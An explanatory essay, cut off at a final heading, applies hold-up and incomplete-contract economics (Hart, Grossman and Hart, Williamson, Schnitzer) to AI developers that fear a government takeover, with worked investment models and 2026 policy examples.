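# Hold-up and underinvestment in AI firms that expect a state takeover

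## The hold-up problem and the ways a state could take over an AI developer

Hold-up is a problem in the economics of contracts that arises when one party to a deal has spent money it cannot recover and the other party uses that fact to demand better terms. A party that expects this has reason to invest less in the first place, so the harm can begin years before anyone makes a demand. Economists developed the theory mostly for pairs of firms, but it also fits a company that its government may one day take over. Developers of advanced AI could be in that position. They spend very large sums on chips, data centres, models and researchers before these earn much, and politicians, columnists and some of the developers' own executives now talk openly about the state taking a share or taking control.

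### A power plant beside a coal mine

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the printed version of his Nobel lecture, gives the example of a coal-burning power plant next to a mine. The two owners sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. Ten years later, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. The mine's owner can now ask a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because hauling coal from another mine may cost the plant a great deal.

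Hart assumes that the plant's owner foresees all this before building. The owner may then put the plant at an equal distance from several mines, and pay more for transport, to avoid depending on one of them. In Hart's model, the only waste for the two firms taken together comes from building this plant instead of a better one. When a dispute arises, both sides can see the facts and they bargain their way to a sensible outcome. Money moves from the plant's owner to the mine's owner, but the plant still burns the right coal.

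The money at risk in a hold-up is a sunk cost, meaning spending that the spender cannot recover afterwards. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a railway line that serves a single mine, where the cost of the line is sunk once it is built. The line is also a specific asset, one worth much more in its present use or relationship than in the next best. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, defines an asset as specific if it loses some of its productive value when the owner tries to redeploy it. Sites, machines, workers' skills, brands, and capacity that a supplier has added for one customer can all be specific. Sunk costs and specific assets overlap, but some sunk costs, such as last year's electricity bill, give nobody the means to extort anything. A furnace designed for one mine's coal does, because it has years of output left that somebody could claim.

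Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use the example of a printing press to show how much the other side can claim after an investment is made. The owner runs the press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running costs are $1,500 a day, and the press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is a quasi-rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep the press running where it stands. It is not profit, because the owner also has to cover $4,000 a day for the purchase of the press, and $5,500 only just pays for everything. If a second publisher would pay at most $3,500, the first can push the price down almost that far before the owner does better by switching, so it can capture almost $2,000 a day. At $3,500 the owner recovers only half the cost of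 the press, and would never have bought it had they expected that price. With no second publisher in the area, the first could capture almost the whole $3,000.

The second publisher's bid is the press owner's outside option, which is what a party gets if it walks away. The owner can also hold up the publisher, for example by reporting a sudden breakdown to a newspaper that cannot wait a day for its press. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. They suggest this is because books are less urgent, so almost any press in the country can print them.

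Williamson argues that a better contract cannot fully prevent hold-up, because people have limited foresight and limited ability to calculate, so every complex contract is incomplete. It cannot specify, in terms a court would enforce, what should happen in every future event. Most of these gaps do no harm, but a gap matters when a large surprise affects a relationship-specific asset, because the stakes are then high and neither side can easily leave.

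In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) use the term "residual control rights" for the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and they equate ownership with holding these rights. In their simplest illustration, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants a further print run that the contract never mentioned. The printer decides whether to do it because the printer owns the press. Selling an asset gives the buyer these rights and much of the bargaining power, since control of the asset changes what each side can do if talks fail. VoxEU, an economics site, also draws this point from Hart's work.

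So the power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, and firms seem to do this in practice. According to the Nobel Prize's *Economic governance* (2009), a summary of the research that earned Williamson his prize, one study found that a coal-burning plant next to a mine is about six times more likely than other coal-burning plants to share an owner with its mine. But after the purchase, the mine's manager is an employee who needs permission to try a new idea and expects the boss to take part of the gain. Hart concludes that the manager will have less incentive to innovate. The managers of an AI company that came under state control would have less incentive for the same reasons.

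### Why the state is an unusual partner

When two firms have a dispute, a court with authority over both can settle it. Klein and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a long-term contract: a guarantee enforced by the government or another outside body, and the threat of losing future business. Both are weaker when a firm's contract is with a state.

Ownership protects a firm less against the state than against a supplier, because the state writes and enforces the law. A legislature that promises to leave a company alone can repeal the promise, and usually no higher authority can make a later legislature keep it. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this, since owners hold every right they have not given away, except those that "the government or some other party" has taken by force. A plant can protect itself by buying the mine that supplies it, but an AI developer cannot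 buy the state. If the two merge, the state has taken over the developer, which is what the developer feared.

The threat of lost business is weaker because a takeover may happen only once. A government needs investors in other industries, which gives it some reason to treat the company fairly, but losing those investors would not help a company that has already lost control.

State promises can still have value. Williamson notes that the credibility of commitments varies between political jurisdictions, and the United States has independent courts and a constitutional duty to pay for what it takes. When Klein and colleagues mentioned in 1978 that their argument applied to states, they were thinking of investment in poor, unstable countries, which they called "opportunistic". Rulers have long had trouble making their promises credible. Williamson cites Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750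 BC in which the parties to a treaty call curses on themselves if they break it, apparently because they had no better way to guarantee their word.

Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), an economics blog post, describes a hypothetical African government that hands its water system to a private French firm for 30 years. If renewal is in doubt as the end of the term approaches, the firm has an incentive to stop maintaining the pipes. If the government instead makes it known early that it will renew, the firm faces less competition and can let the service to customers slip.

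A state also has more ways to apply pressure than a mine does. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government with a stake in an AI company could be its shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority all at once. Some of these roles let the government shrink the company's outside option, as if the first publisher in the printing example could forbid the second to bid. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in a prospectus that export restrictions in June 2026 had led it to disable two models for all customers, and that similar actions could follow (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

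### The routes to a takeover

A takeover, in the broad sense, is any act that gives a state control of an AI developer or a large share of its returns. The four main routes in the United States differ in what the owners keep.

The most straightforward way for a state to take over an AI developer is to buy or seize its shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" for private property but does not otherwise limit what the government may seize, so it could seize corporate stock. In his simplest model, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, and the government takes control by paying $200 million. Shareholders might go to court over the price. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when Porcaro wrote, and he argues that the government might get it for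 much less. Since a state's own orders can depress the price of a developer's shares, a state that pays the market price has some influence over how much it pays. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, instead calls for expropriating the AI companies and suggests giving their owners "$20 and bus fare".

The second route is an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to a *Fortune* passage reposted on SoylentNews in March 2026, the act lets the president designate goods as critical and strategic, and the businesses concerned must then accept the government's contracts. The owners keep their shares but lose the right to refuse the government as a customer. The Defense Department had just threatened Anthropic with such an order in a dispute over military use of its models.

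A compulsory equity stake would give the state part of the returns, and perhaps votes as well. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?*, a Reuters column of June 2026, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to hold 50% of the big AI companies, while officials in the Trump administration had talked to developers about ceding shares voluntarily. The precedent is the 10% stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares had quintupled by the time of the column, so the stake did its other owners no visible harm. But President Trump said that he "should have asked for more", which would be unwelcome to investors considering the next such deal. Small holdings can also carry large powers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable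 plant in Illinois.

The last route is gradual control through security rules and licences, often called "soft nationalization", though the term is used loosely. *Fortune* applied it to the Defense Production Act threat, and the R Street Institute uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing. The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, describes a sequence of stages. The government first learns what developers are doing through reporting duties and tests of models. It then requires permission for some activities, such as large training runs or the release of models with dangerous abilities. After that, it draws developers into classified work and directs part of their computing capacity. It seriously considers outright seizure only if these steps fall short or in a crisis.

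The argument for expecting regulation rather than ownership is that a government worried about cyberattacks or weapons wants a say over particular uses of AI, which it can get without owning the developer. Ownership would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Rules avoid most of these questions, and US courts seldom treat a rule that narrows what owners may do as a taking that requires payment. The effect on investors depends on the rule. A reporting duty costs little, but a state that can block the release of a finished model controls when the investment starts to pay, and it may owe nothing for the delay.

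The Cairo Review's analysis argues that Beijing has less need to seize AI companies because it can already steer them through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. It adds that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Kalash notes reports suggesting that the Indian government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

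### Who expects a takeover

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the approach of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would lead the US government to organize something like a new Manhattan Project and fold the leading labs into it.

Executives discussed a state takeover in early 2026, during the Anthropic dispute. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, warning that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the armed forces. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called this a good point. In a question session, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), but he did not think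 this was "super likely on the current trajectory". According to SoylentNews, a developer asked in the same session whether OpenAI's government contracts would require it to give the Defense Department such a system. Katherine Mulligan, who ran the company's national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy." In Hart's terms, she was claiming that OpenAI held the residual control rights. A takeover by any of the four routes would put that claim in doubt.

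Analysts writing later in 2026 mostly thought outright seizure unlikely and partial control likely. In July, Kalash judged seizure improbable in most democracies but held that nationalization had already begun if equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes count. The Cairo Review's analysis described the United States as "not close to formal nationalization". It listed four developments that could change this: a model that crosses a recognized threshold of dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also noted that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and interpreted this as contingency planning.

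These are opinions, and several come from people with something to gain. Karp's company sells software to the military, and Altman spoke while his company was negotiating with the Pentagon. None of them gave a probability. But investment depends on what the people who approve the spending believe, and a modest chance of losing control can change their decision about an asset that takes years to pay for itself.

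In theory, a firm that expects a takeover would cut some investments more than others. Klein and colleagues expect fewer specific investments. Williamson expects firms to replace specific assets with general-purpose ones, and some projects never to start. Hart points to the investments that a contract cannot specify, since a government could agree in advance to pay for the others. These descriptions may not cover the same items in an AI developer's budget, so it is unclear which spending a developer that expects a takeover would cut first.

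## The basic model of investing when the state can take the return

A developer would cut its investment more if it expected to keep less of the return. Grossman and Hart built the standard model of this problem in 1986, and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended it to any number of people and assets.

### Investing first and bargaining later

Grossman and Hart's model has two dates. At the first, the parties agree who owns which assets, and then each invests. The contract cannot specify these investments, because they are too complex to describe or no court could check them. At the second date, the parties bargain over the decisions that the contract left open. If the talks fail, each owner makes those decisions for its own assets. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split the gains from agreement equally.

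By then the cost of the investment is sunk, so it doesn't affect the bargaining. The outcome depends on the value at stake and on what each party would get without a deal. The firm knows this at the first date, when it decides how much to spend.

Suppose a firm can spend I billion dollars on a new AI system, which will then be worth 20√I billion dollars. Returns diminish, so the first $25 billion creates $100 billion of value and the next $75 billion creates only another $100 billion. The joint gain of the firm and the state, 20√I − I, is largest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of value. This happens when 10/√I = 1, so the best level of spending is $100 billion. The system is then worth $200 billion and the joint gain is $100 billion.

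A firm that keeps only a share s of the value chooses I to maximize s × 20√I − I. It invests until 10s/√I = 1, so it spends 100s². If the firm can earn nothing without the state's agreement, an even split gives s = 0.5. The firm then spends 25, the system is worth 100, and the joint gain falls to 75. The last dollar spent adds two dollars of value, but the firm keeps only one of them, so it has no reason to spend more.

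Of that 75 billion dollars, the firm gets 25 billion and the state gets 50 billion. Both would do better if the state could commit to taking a fixed 60 billion, whatever the firm spent, because the firm would then spend 100 billion and clear 40 billion. But once the firm had spent the money, the state could get 100 billion by taking half the return instead, so it would have a reason to break its commitment.

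As in Hart's coal example, the parties always reach a deal, so the breakdown in talks that distorts the investment never happens. Similarly, a state could reduce a developer's spending without ever taking it over, as long as the developer believed a takeover was possible.

### A takeover that may never come

An even split with the state is a harsh assumption for a developer that today deals mostly with private customers. Suppose instead that a takeover happens with probability p, that the state then pays a fraction c of what the system is worth, and that otherwise the firm keeps everything. The kept share is

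s = 1 − p(1 − c).

With a 30% chance of takeover and compensation at half of value, the firm expects to keep a share s = 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 of the return. It spends about 72 instead of 100, but the joint gain falls only from 100 to about 98.

The joint gain falls so little because the firm drops its least valuable spending first. The 27.75 billion dollars that it no longer spends would have created 30 billion of value, so the loss is 2.25 billion. Spending falls by 100(1 − s²), while the joint gain falls by 100(1 − s)². If the share of the return that the firm expects to lose, 1 − s, is half as large, the cut in spending is roughly half as large but the loss is only a quarter as large. Investment can therefore drop visibly with only a small economic loss when the chance of a takeover and the compensation are both moderate.

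This result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the system's value rises with the 0.8 power of spending instead of the square root, scaled so that 100 is still the best level, the system is worth 125 at that level and the joint gain is 25. A firm that keeps 0.85 of the value now spends only 44, and the joint gain falls by about a sixth. A developer that expects returns to diminish slowly therefore changes its spending a lot when the share it keeps changes a little.

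Projects that cannot be scaled down are another exception. Suppose the firm must spend 80 billion dollars on a site and a power supply before any of the spending in the example can begin. With no risk of takeover, it would expect to gain 100 − 80 = 20 billion and would go ahead. With s = 0.85, it expects only 72 billion from the later spending, which doesn't cover the 80 billion, so it never starts and a small wedge eliminates the entire gain.

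The formula assumes that compensation rises with the value of the system. If the state instead paid a fixed sum, however large, the owners would get nothing extra for spending more, so s would be 0.7 and spending would fall to 49. Full compensation (c = 1) removes the cut in spending and might even lead the firm to spend too much.

### What ownership changes

A state can also get a share of the value by refusing to buy, or by withholding something the firm needs, and bargaining from there. The firm's kept share then depends on its outside option. Suppose that the firm could earn a fraction λ of the system's value by dealing with others. It gets λ in any case, and half of the remaining 1 − λ, so

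s = λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2.

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, describes the same result as an investor giving half the weight to the value the two sides create together and half to the value of walking away, which determines its bargaining position. The weight on walking away restores some of the lost incentive, but not all of it, because the investment is worth less elsewhere.

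A firm that owns its data centres and models could take them to other customers, so λ might be 0.6. If the state took those assets and only the people could leave, λ might be 0.1. The table shows results for these two illustrative values beside the earlier cases, in billions of dollars.

| Case | Kept share s | Spending | Joint gain | State's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover possible | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
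| 30% chance of takeover at half of value | 0.85 | 72 | 98 | 26 |
| Bargaining, firm owns its assets (λ = 0.6) | 0.80 | 64 | 96 | 32 |
| Bargaining, only its people can leave (λ = 0.1) | 0.55 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Bargaining, no outside option | 0.50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

Losing ownership cuts the firm's spending from 64 to 30, even though the two sides bargain in the same way before and after. Investment depends on how much the firm's outside option rises with each extra dollar it spends. A firm guaranteed 30 billion dollars elsewhere, whatever it spent here, would have a stronger bargaining position but would still invest only 25.

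In Grossman and Hart's model, an owner can also invest too much. If its investments yield the most when it uses the assets purely in its own interest, it has an incentive to prepare for that outcome. Hart and Moore rule this out by assuming that an investment always yields the most when everyone cooperates and all the assets are available, and they find underinvestment under every pattern of ownership. In their model, the investments are in people's skills and the machines are already in place. But much of an AI developer's spending goes into the machines themselves, which stay with whoever owns them.

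Grossman and Hart tested their idea on insurance agents. An agent who serves clients well is rewarded later, through renewals, and the insurance company can reduce that reward by raising prices. An agent who owns the client list can move the clients to another insurer. We would therefore expect agents to own the list where renewals depend on their effort. Consistent with this, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance, where clients seldom switch. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because companies and agents chose these arrangements themselves and the two kinds of insurance differ in other ways.

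The size of the effect also depends on how people bargain. Moore reports that the economists de Meza and Lockwood found the predictions can change radically under a different bargaining game. In a common alternative, an outside offer affects the price only if it is better than an even split. With λ = 0.6, the firm would then get 0.6 and spend 36. With λ = 0.1, its outside offer would not affect the price, so it would get 0.5 and spend 25. Ownership would still increase spending, but by much less than in the table.

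### Who is indispensable

Hart and Moore use the example of a luxury yacht to explain who should own an asset. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon and expects a third of the 240. That is only 80, less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef only has to bargain with the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then expects 120 and learns the cuisine.

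The tycoon is indispensable to the yacht, meaning that without the tycoon, access to the yacht adds nothing to the return on anyone else's investment. Hart and Moore prove that an indispensable person should own the asset, even if that person invests nothing. The others need that person's consent anyway, so they lose nothing by this arrangement, whereas any other owner may be one more person they have to pay. If only one party invests, that party should own everything. If everyone is indispensable, it makes no difference who owns what.

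A state could be in the position of the tycoon, who is indispensable, or of the skipper, who is not. Unlike the skipper, a state can make itself indispensable by law. If a developer cannot sell its system without a licence, the model gives no reason to think that state ownership would reduce investment any further. If the state isn't needed but gains a veto anyway, it resembles the skipper who owns the yacht. A firm that already splits the value equally with one large customer would then have to split it three ways. Its share would fall from a half to a third, its spending from 25 to 11, and the joint gain from 75 to 56. Hart and Moore show that an outsider who contributes nothing should have no control rights, provided that the others can, if necessary, divide control among themselves by lottery. A government that wants a stake would answer that it contributes something, such as protection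 against theft or attack, and the argument would then be about how much that contribution is worth.

Researchers can be indispensable too. Hart notes that a power plant would gain little from buying a coal mine if nobody could replace the mine's manager, who could demand a huge pay rise for switching to cleaner coal. A state that seized a developer whose models depended on its staff would face the same demand. Usually no single person is that important, so Hart and Moore consider a key group, more than half of whom are needed. They conclude that such a group should control the asset by majority vote, much as in a partnership.

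But the people who can leave are often not the people who invested. In another of Hart's examples, an investor lends a manager 100 for a project that will yield 120 and is worthless without the manager. Once the money is spent, the manager threatens to quit and gets the debt cut to 60. An investor who foresees this does not lend. The λ = 0.1 row of the table treats the firm's owners and staff as a single party. In a real AI developer, the researchers would hold the outside option. Shareholders who had paid for the chips and lost them without compensation would have nothing left to bargain with.

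### Effort after the state becomes the owner

So far the loss has come from spending that the firm holds back before a takeover, but the takeover itself can cause a larger loss. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government's choice between running a service itself and hiring a private contractor, with prisons as the main example. A manager can put effort into ideas that improve quality and into ideas that cut costs but usually do some harm to quality. No contract covers either kind.

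A private contractor can cut costs without the government's permission and keeps all the savings. To profit from improving quality, the contractor has to persuade the government to pay more, and gets half of the gain. A manager employed by the state needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. The state can also dismiss the manager and carry out part of the idea with a replacement. If dismissing the manager would lose a fraction m of the idea's value, the manager gets only m/2 of the gain.

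In the running example, let I now stand for the cost of the staff's effort. An irreplaceable manager (m = 1) keeps a share of 0.5 and puts in 25. If the state could get half the value without the manager, the manager's share would fall to 0.25, the effort to about 6, and the joint gain to about 44 instead of 100. A 30% chance of this outcome would reduce the expected gain from the developer's next project to about 83, a far larger loss than the 2 billion dollars from the earlier fall in spending. This loss arises only for effort that the state cannot specify, since a state that owned the developer could order chips and pay for them itself.

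In the basic version of the model, the manager underinvests even though the official on the other side of the bargain is honest and wants what is best for the rest of society. Hart and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the official gave the manager's welfare the same weight as everyone else's. It arises because the official bargains on behalf of the public, as most people would want.

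The model also includes a case for state ownership. The private contractor ignores the damage that cost-cutting does to quality and so cuts too much. Hart and colleagues find that public ownership is better when this damage cancels out nearly all the savings and either quality improvements matter little or the manager is hard to replace. An AI developer that saves money by testing its systems less before release could be an example, if other people bear most of the harm. The joint gain of 20√I − I leaves out such harm. If the harm grows with spending, the level of spending that is best for the firm and state together is too high for society, and some of the reduction caused by a takeover threat may be beneficial.

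Hart and colleagues add that any regulatory policy can be seen as an incomplete contract between the government and a private firm. An AI developer under strict rules therefore counts as a private firm in their model. It keeps control over whatever the rules don't cover, and it has more reason to develop new ideas than it would as a state agency.

### Contracts that would reveal the truth

The model assumes that the parties cannot write a contract good enough to prevent hold-up. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. The firm in the model cannot describe future events, but it can work out what each investment is likely to pay, since otherwise it would not foresee the hold-up. Maskin and Tirole show that parties who can do this can write a contract about payoffs, fill in the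 physical details later, and do as well as if they had been able to describe every event from the start.

The difficulty is that both parties know the payoffs but a court does not. Hart uses the mine and the power plant again to explain how a contract could reveal them. Suppose the mine's manager reports that clean coal costs 60 to dig. The plant can accept the report or challenge it by claiming that the cost is 40. If it challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply the coal at 50, halfway between the two figures. If the true cost is 40, the manager gains by supplying, which proves that the report was false, and the third party passes the fine on to the plant. If the true cost is 60, the manager would lose money by supplying and refuses, and the plant pays a fine for its mistaken challenge. The plant therefore challenges only false reports,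 and a manager who expects this tells the truth.

In the running example, such a contract could let the firm keep all of its system's value above a fixed payment to the state. The firm's kept share on its last dollar would again be 1, so it would spend 100.

The replies concentrate on whether the fines would survive. When two parties care only about expected money, a penalty for one is a gain for the other, so punishing both requires an outsider to collect the money. If there is no such outsider and the parties can always renegotiate, a contract that relies on these fines fails. Hart says that he and Moore, and separately Segal, showed this in 1999. Hart and Moore's paper, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), directly answered Maskin and Tirole. But Hart says he is uncomfortable with such strong assumptions. Maskin and Tirole's result holds even with renegotiation if the parties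 dislike risk, because a lottery that both would rather avoid can replace the fine. Maskin (2002) restated this defence in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*.

A second objection is that the two sides may have different information. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, show that the standard mechanism of this type then stops producing even roughly truthful reports, even if the difference is arbitrarily small. They consider a wide class of differences, whereas *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, covers only cases where each side knows its own preferences best, on the grounds that this is typical. A developer and a government, however, would probably disagree widely about what a new model could do and what it was worth. The 2012 article also suggests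 that outside options, which ownership can provide, help when the parties have different information, an idea close to Grossman and Hart's starting point.

Hart's main argument against clever contracts is that he knows of none in use, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their paper. If judges were the only obstacle, he argues, some would have learned to enforce them by now. He concludes that people are not as rational as the models require. Moore concedes that after twenty-five years nobody has a watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete, though he doesn't think this is fatal. So the theory predicts underinvestment well enough but doesn't fully explain why the parties fail to prevent it.

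### Whether such a contract could bind a state

This dispute matters less than it seems for a takeover by a state, because both sides assume enforcement. Maskin and Tirole ask whether the parties can write a good enough contract. Hart and Moore assume that whatever ownership the parties agree on will be enforced, and Moore describes the society in the model as "legally structured". Enforcement is not assured against a state, which could cancel the fine or forbid the third party to pay it.

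An older model by the economist Paul Grout, which Grossman and Hart distinguish from their own in a footnote, is closer to this case. In Grout's model, everyone can see the investment and nothing is too complex to write into a contract. The firm still underinvests because the parties cannot make binding contracts at all, so describing the future better would not help.

The state might still make its promise credible by depositing money with someone beyond its reach, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. In the example where the state promised to take only 60 billion dollars, it could get 100 billion by insisting on an even split once the firm had spent its money, so the deposit would have to exceed 40 billion. If the state could seize the system and run it without the firm, the deposit would have to exceed 140 billion. Few governments would hand over that much, especially to a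 foreign institution.

Paying in advance is more practical. Hart notes that hold-up no longer distorts an investment that a contract can specify, because the stronger party can compensate the weaker one at the start. Suppose the state will later take half the value but pays half the bills as they fall due. The firm then maximizes 10√I − I/2 and spends 100 again. The state ends up with 50, as it did under the even split, and the firm's gain doubles from 25 to 50. This works without a promise about the future, because the state has already paid by the time it takes its share. But the state can share only the costs it can check, and an invoice for chips is much easier to check than whether a research team was working on its best idea.

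Courts can also protect investment. If investors believe a court will make the state pay close to full value, c is high and the kept share stays near 1, even when a takeover is likely. With a 30% chance of takeover, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 raises spending from 72 to 94. Courts offer less protection against orders that lower the firm's value before a takeover and against rules that require no payment. In those cases, a developer mostly has to rely on the state's own reasons for restraint.

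## Why a state might hold back, and when it would stop

A state that can take a company's returns may still leave most of them alone if it wants the company, or others like it, to keep investing. The basic model leaves this reason out because the state and the company deal with each other only once. Economists added it by modeling dealings that repeat year after year. They mostly had in mind foreign firms with mines, oil fields and factories in poor countries, where no court could make the government keep its promises.

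This kind of restraint depends on a relationship with no known end. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, the working paper behind a 1994 article, point out that the state would certainly expropriate the investor if there were only one period, or in a period known to be the last.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, described how a government's restraint weakens in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his argument. Before a company invests, it has the stronger bargaining position because it can go to another country and has skills that the host government lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine, it can't move the mine and loses bargaining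 power. Local firms learn the business, and if the mine turns out richer than anyone expected, the original terms look too generous. The government then demands higher taxes or takes the mine.

Vernon's theory fitted the nationalizations of the early 1970s, but governments almost stopped nationalizing soon afterwards. Andersson notes that this seems to contradict a theory in which governments grow stronger with time. Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, draws on earlier work by Stephen Kobrin for one explanation, which is that by the late 1970s regulations gave governments the control they had wanted from ownership. If so, governments were still taking control from firms, but less visibly. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, add that investment treaties now protect foreign investors from renegotiation, but an American AI developer has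 no such treaty with its own government.

### Skill that leaves with the investor

Eaton and Gersovitz's *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (working paper 1982, article 1984) examines what a government immediately loses when it expropriates. In the model, a country produces with workers, capital and managerial services, meaning technical knowledge, organization and access to foreign markets. The government can seize the plant and equipment, but the foreign managers then leave and nobody can replace them. The government therefore compares getting all of a smaller output with getting its current share of a larger one.

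Investors can make the same comparison, and they stop building at the point where seizure would begin to pay. In the basic version of the model, no government seizes anything, yet the country ends up with too little capital and is poorer than if it had no power to seize. A penalty for seizure makes the country richer when many investors compete, because they then build more. With only one investor, the penalty makes the country poorer, because that investor builds no more than before and pays the government less.

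Eaton and Gersovitz also find that when a country has more managers of its own, seizure becomes more attractive, foreign investment falls, and national income may fall too. In a further version, nobody knows how many local managers there will be until after the money is spent. Investors then accept some risk, and the government seizes the firm if it turns out to have enough managers to run it. An investor may also choose a worse technology because it would be less useful to a government that seized it.

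### Investment that starts small and grows

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company invests, output depends partly on luck, and the government decides how much of the output to keep. The government can keep everything, but then the company never invests again, and the government cannot run the project alone. Both sides discount the future at the same rate. In the basic version, the capital wears out completely each period, so the company has to reinvest every time.

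They find that investment starts below the efficient level and rises in steps, never falling. The government receives nothing until the step that takes investment to its highest level. The delay helps because the government would lose the promised payment if it seized the investment. As the payment gets closer, it is worth more to the government, so the company can invest more without tempting the government to seize.

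In their worked example, output is zero in half of all periods, and in the other half it rises with investment. If the efficient level of investment is 100 and a payment next period is worth seven eighths of a payment now, the company's best plan starts at about 26. Each good period raises investment, first to 43, then to 70, then to 100, and a bad period leaves it unchanged. If a payment next period were worth less than two thirds of a payment now, investment would never reach 100. An AI developer racing its rivals may not be able to start so slowly.

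Both sides would gain from starting over after a seizure, which also weakens the threat never to invest again. Thomas and Worrall repeat the analysis for a state that expects to start over. In one simple case, efficient investment then requires a payment next period to be worth at least 0.71 times as much as the same payment now, instead of 0.5.

### What the state must receive

*Expropriation and Control Rights* (Schnitzer 1996, published as an article in 1999) models gradual or "creeping" expropriation, in which the state leaves the owner in place but raises taxes and charges. The firm invests once. Each year it chooses whether to produce in the country or move production elsewhere, and the state then sets a tax that can be as high as the year's entire return. If the state takes more than the two sides agreed, the firm withdraws for good.

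Let T be the yearly tax, R the project's yearly return, and r what the state can get each year after the firm has withdrawn. Let δ be the state's yearly discount factor, meaning the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive in a year. The state holds back if a stream of T is worth at least as much as R now and r in every later year:

T/(1 − δ) ≥ R + δr/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (R − T)/(R − r).

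Suppose the state gains 20 billion dollars a year by holding back, while seizing would bring it 100 billion at once and 8 billion a year afterwards. The condition is then δ ≥ 80/92, or about 0.87. Seizing brings the state an extra 80 billion now but costs it 12 billion in every later year, which is like borrowing 80 billion at 15% interest and never repaying the principal. A patient state that can borrow at a lower rate should hold back.

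The same condition gives the smallest tax that keeps the state from seizing the firm, (1 − δ)R + δr. With a discount factor of 0.95, this tax is 12.6 billion, so the firm can keep at most 87.4 billion of each year's 100 billion. If that does not repay the cost of the project at its best size, the firm builds a smaller one or none. This underinvestment also occurs in the basic model, but here the share the firm keeps depends on the state's patience and on what the state could earn alone.

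Schnitzer's less obvious result is that investment can also fail because the firm can leave too easily. Suppose the firm could earn 90 billion a year by moving production abroad. It would then pay at most 10 billion to stay, but the state needs 12.6 billion to hold back. No tax satisfies both, so the state would take everything at the first chance and the firm never builds, although producing in the country would have made the two better off together. A larger project may solve this if it earns the firm much more from staying without increasing the gain from leaving. The firm may therefore build more than the efficient amount, to make staying valuable enough that it will pay the state a share the state would not want to lose.

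This qualifies the earlier conclusion that a better outside option raises investment. It does so only until the option is so good that the firm's promise to stay and pay is no longer believable. A developer that spread its data centres over many countries for safety might therefore give its home government more reason to seize what it can now.

Irregular returns make restraint harder, because the state is most tempted to take over in a good year and there is nothing to share in a bad one. If the same average return of 100 billion a year arrives as 1,000 billion in one year out of ten, Schnitzer's formula implies that the state needs an average of almost 40 billion a year to hold back, about three times as much as before. This is unfavourable for the developer if AI returns come in a few enormous years.

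Schnitzer offers an explanation for tax holidays, the tax-free early years that many poor countries give foreign investors. A government may be able to credibly promise what it will do in office, but not what its successors will do, so it gives its concessions while it is in power.

### Hard times and short terms in office

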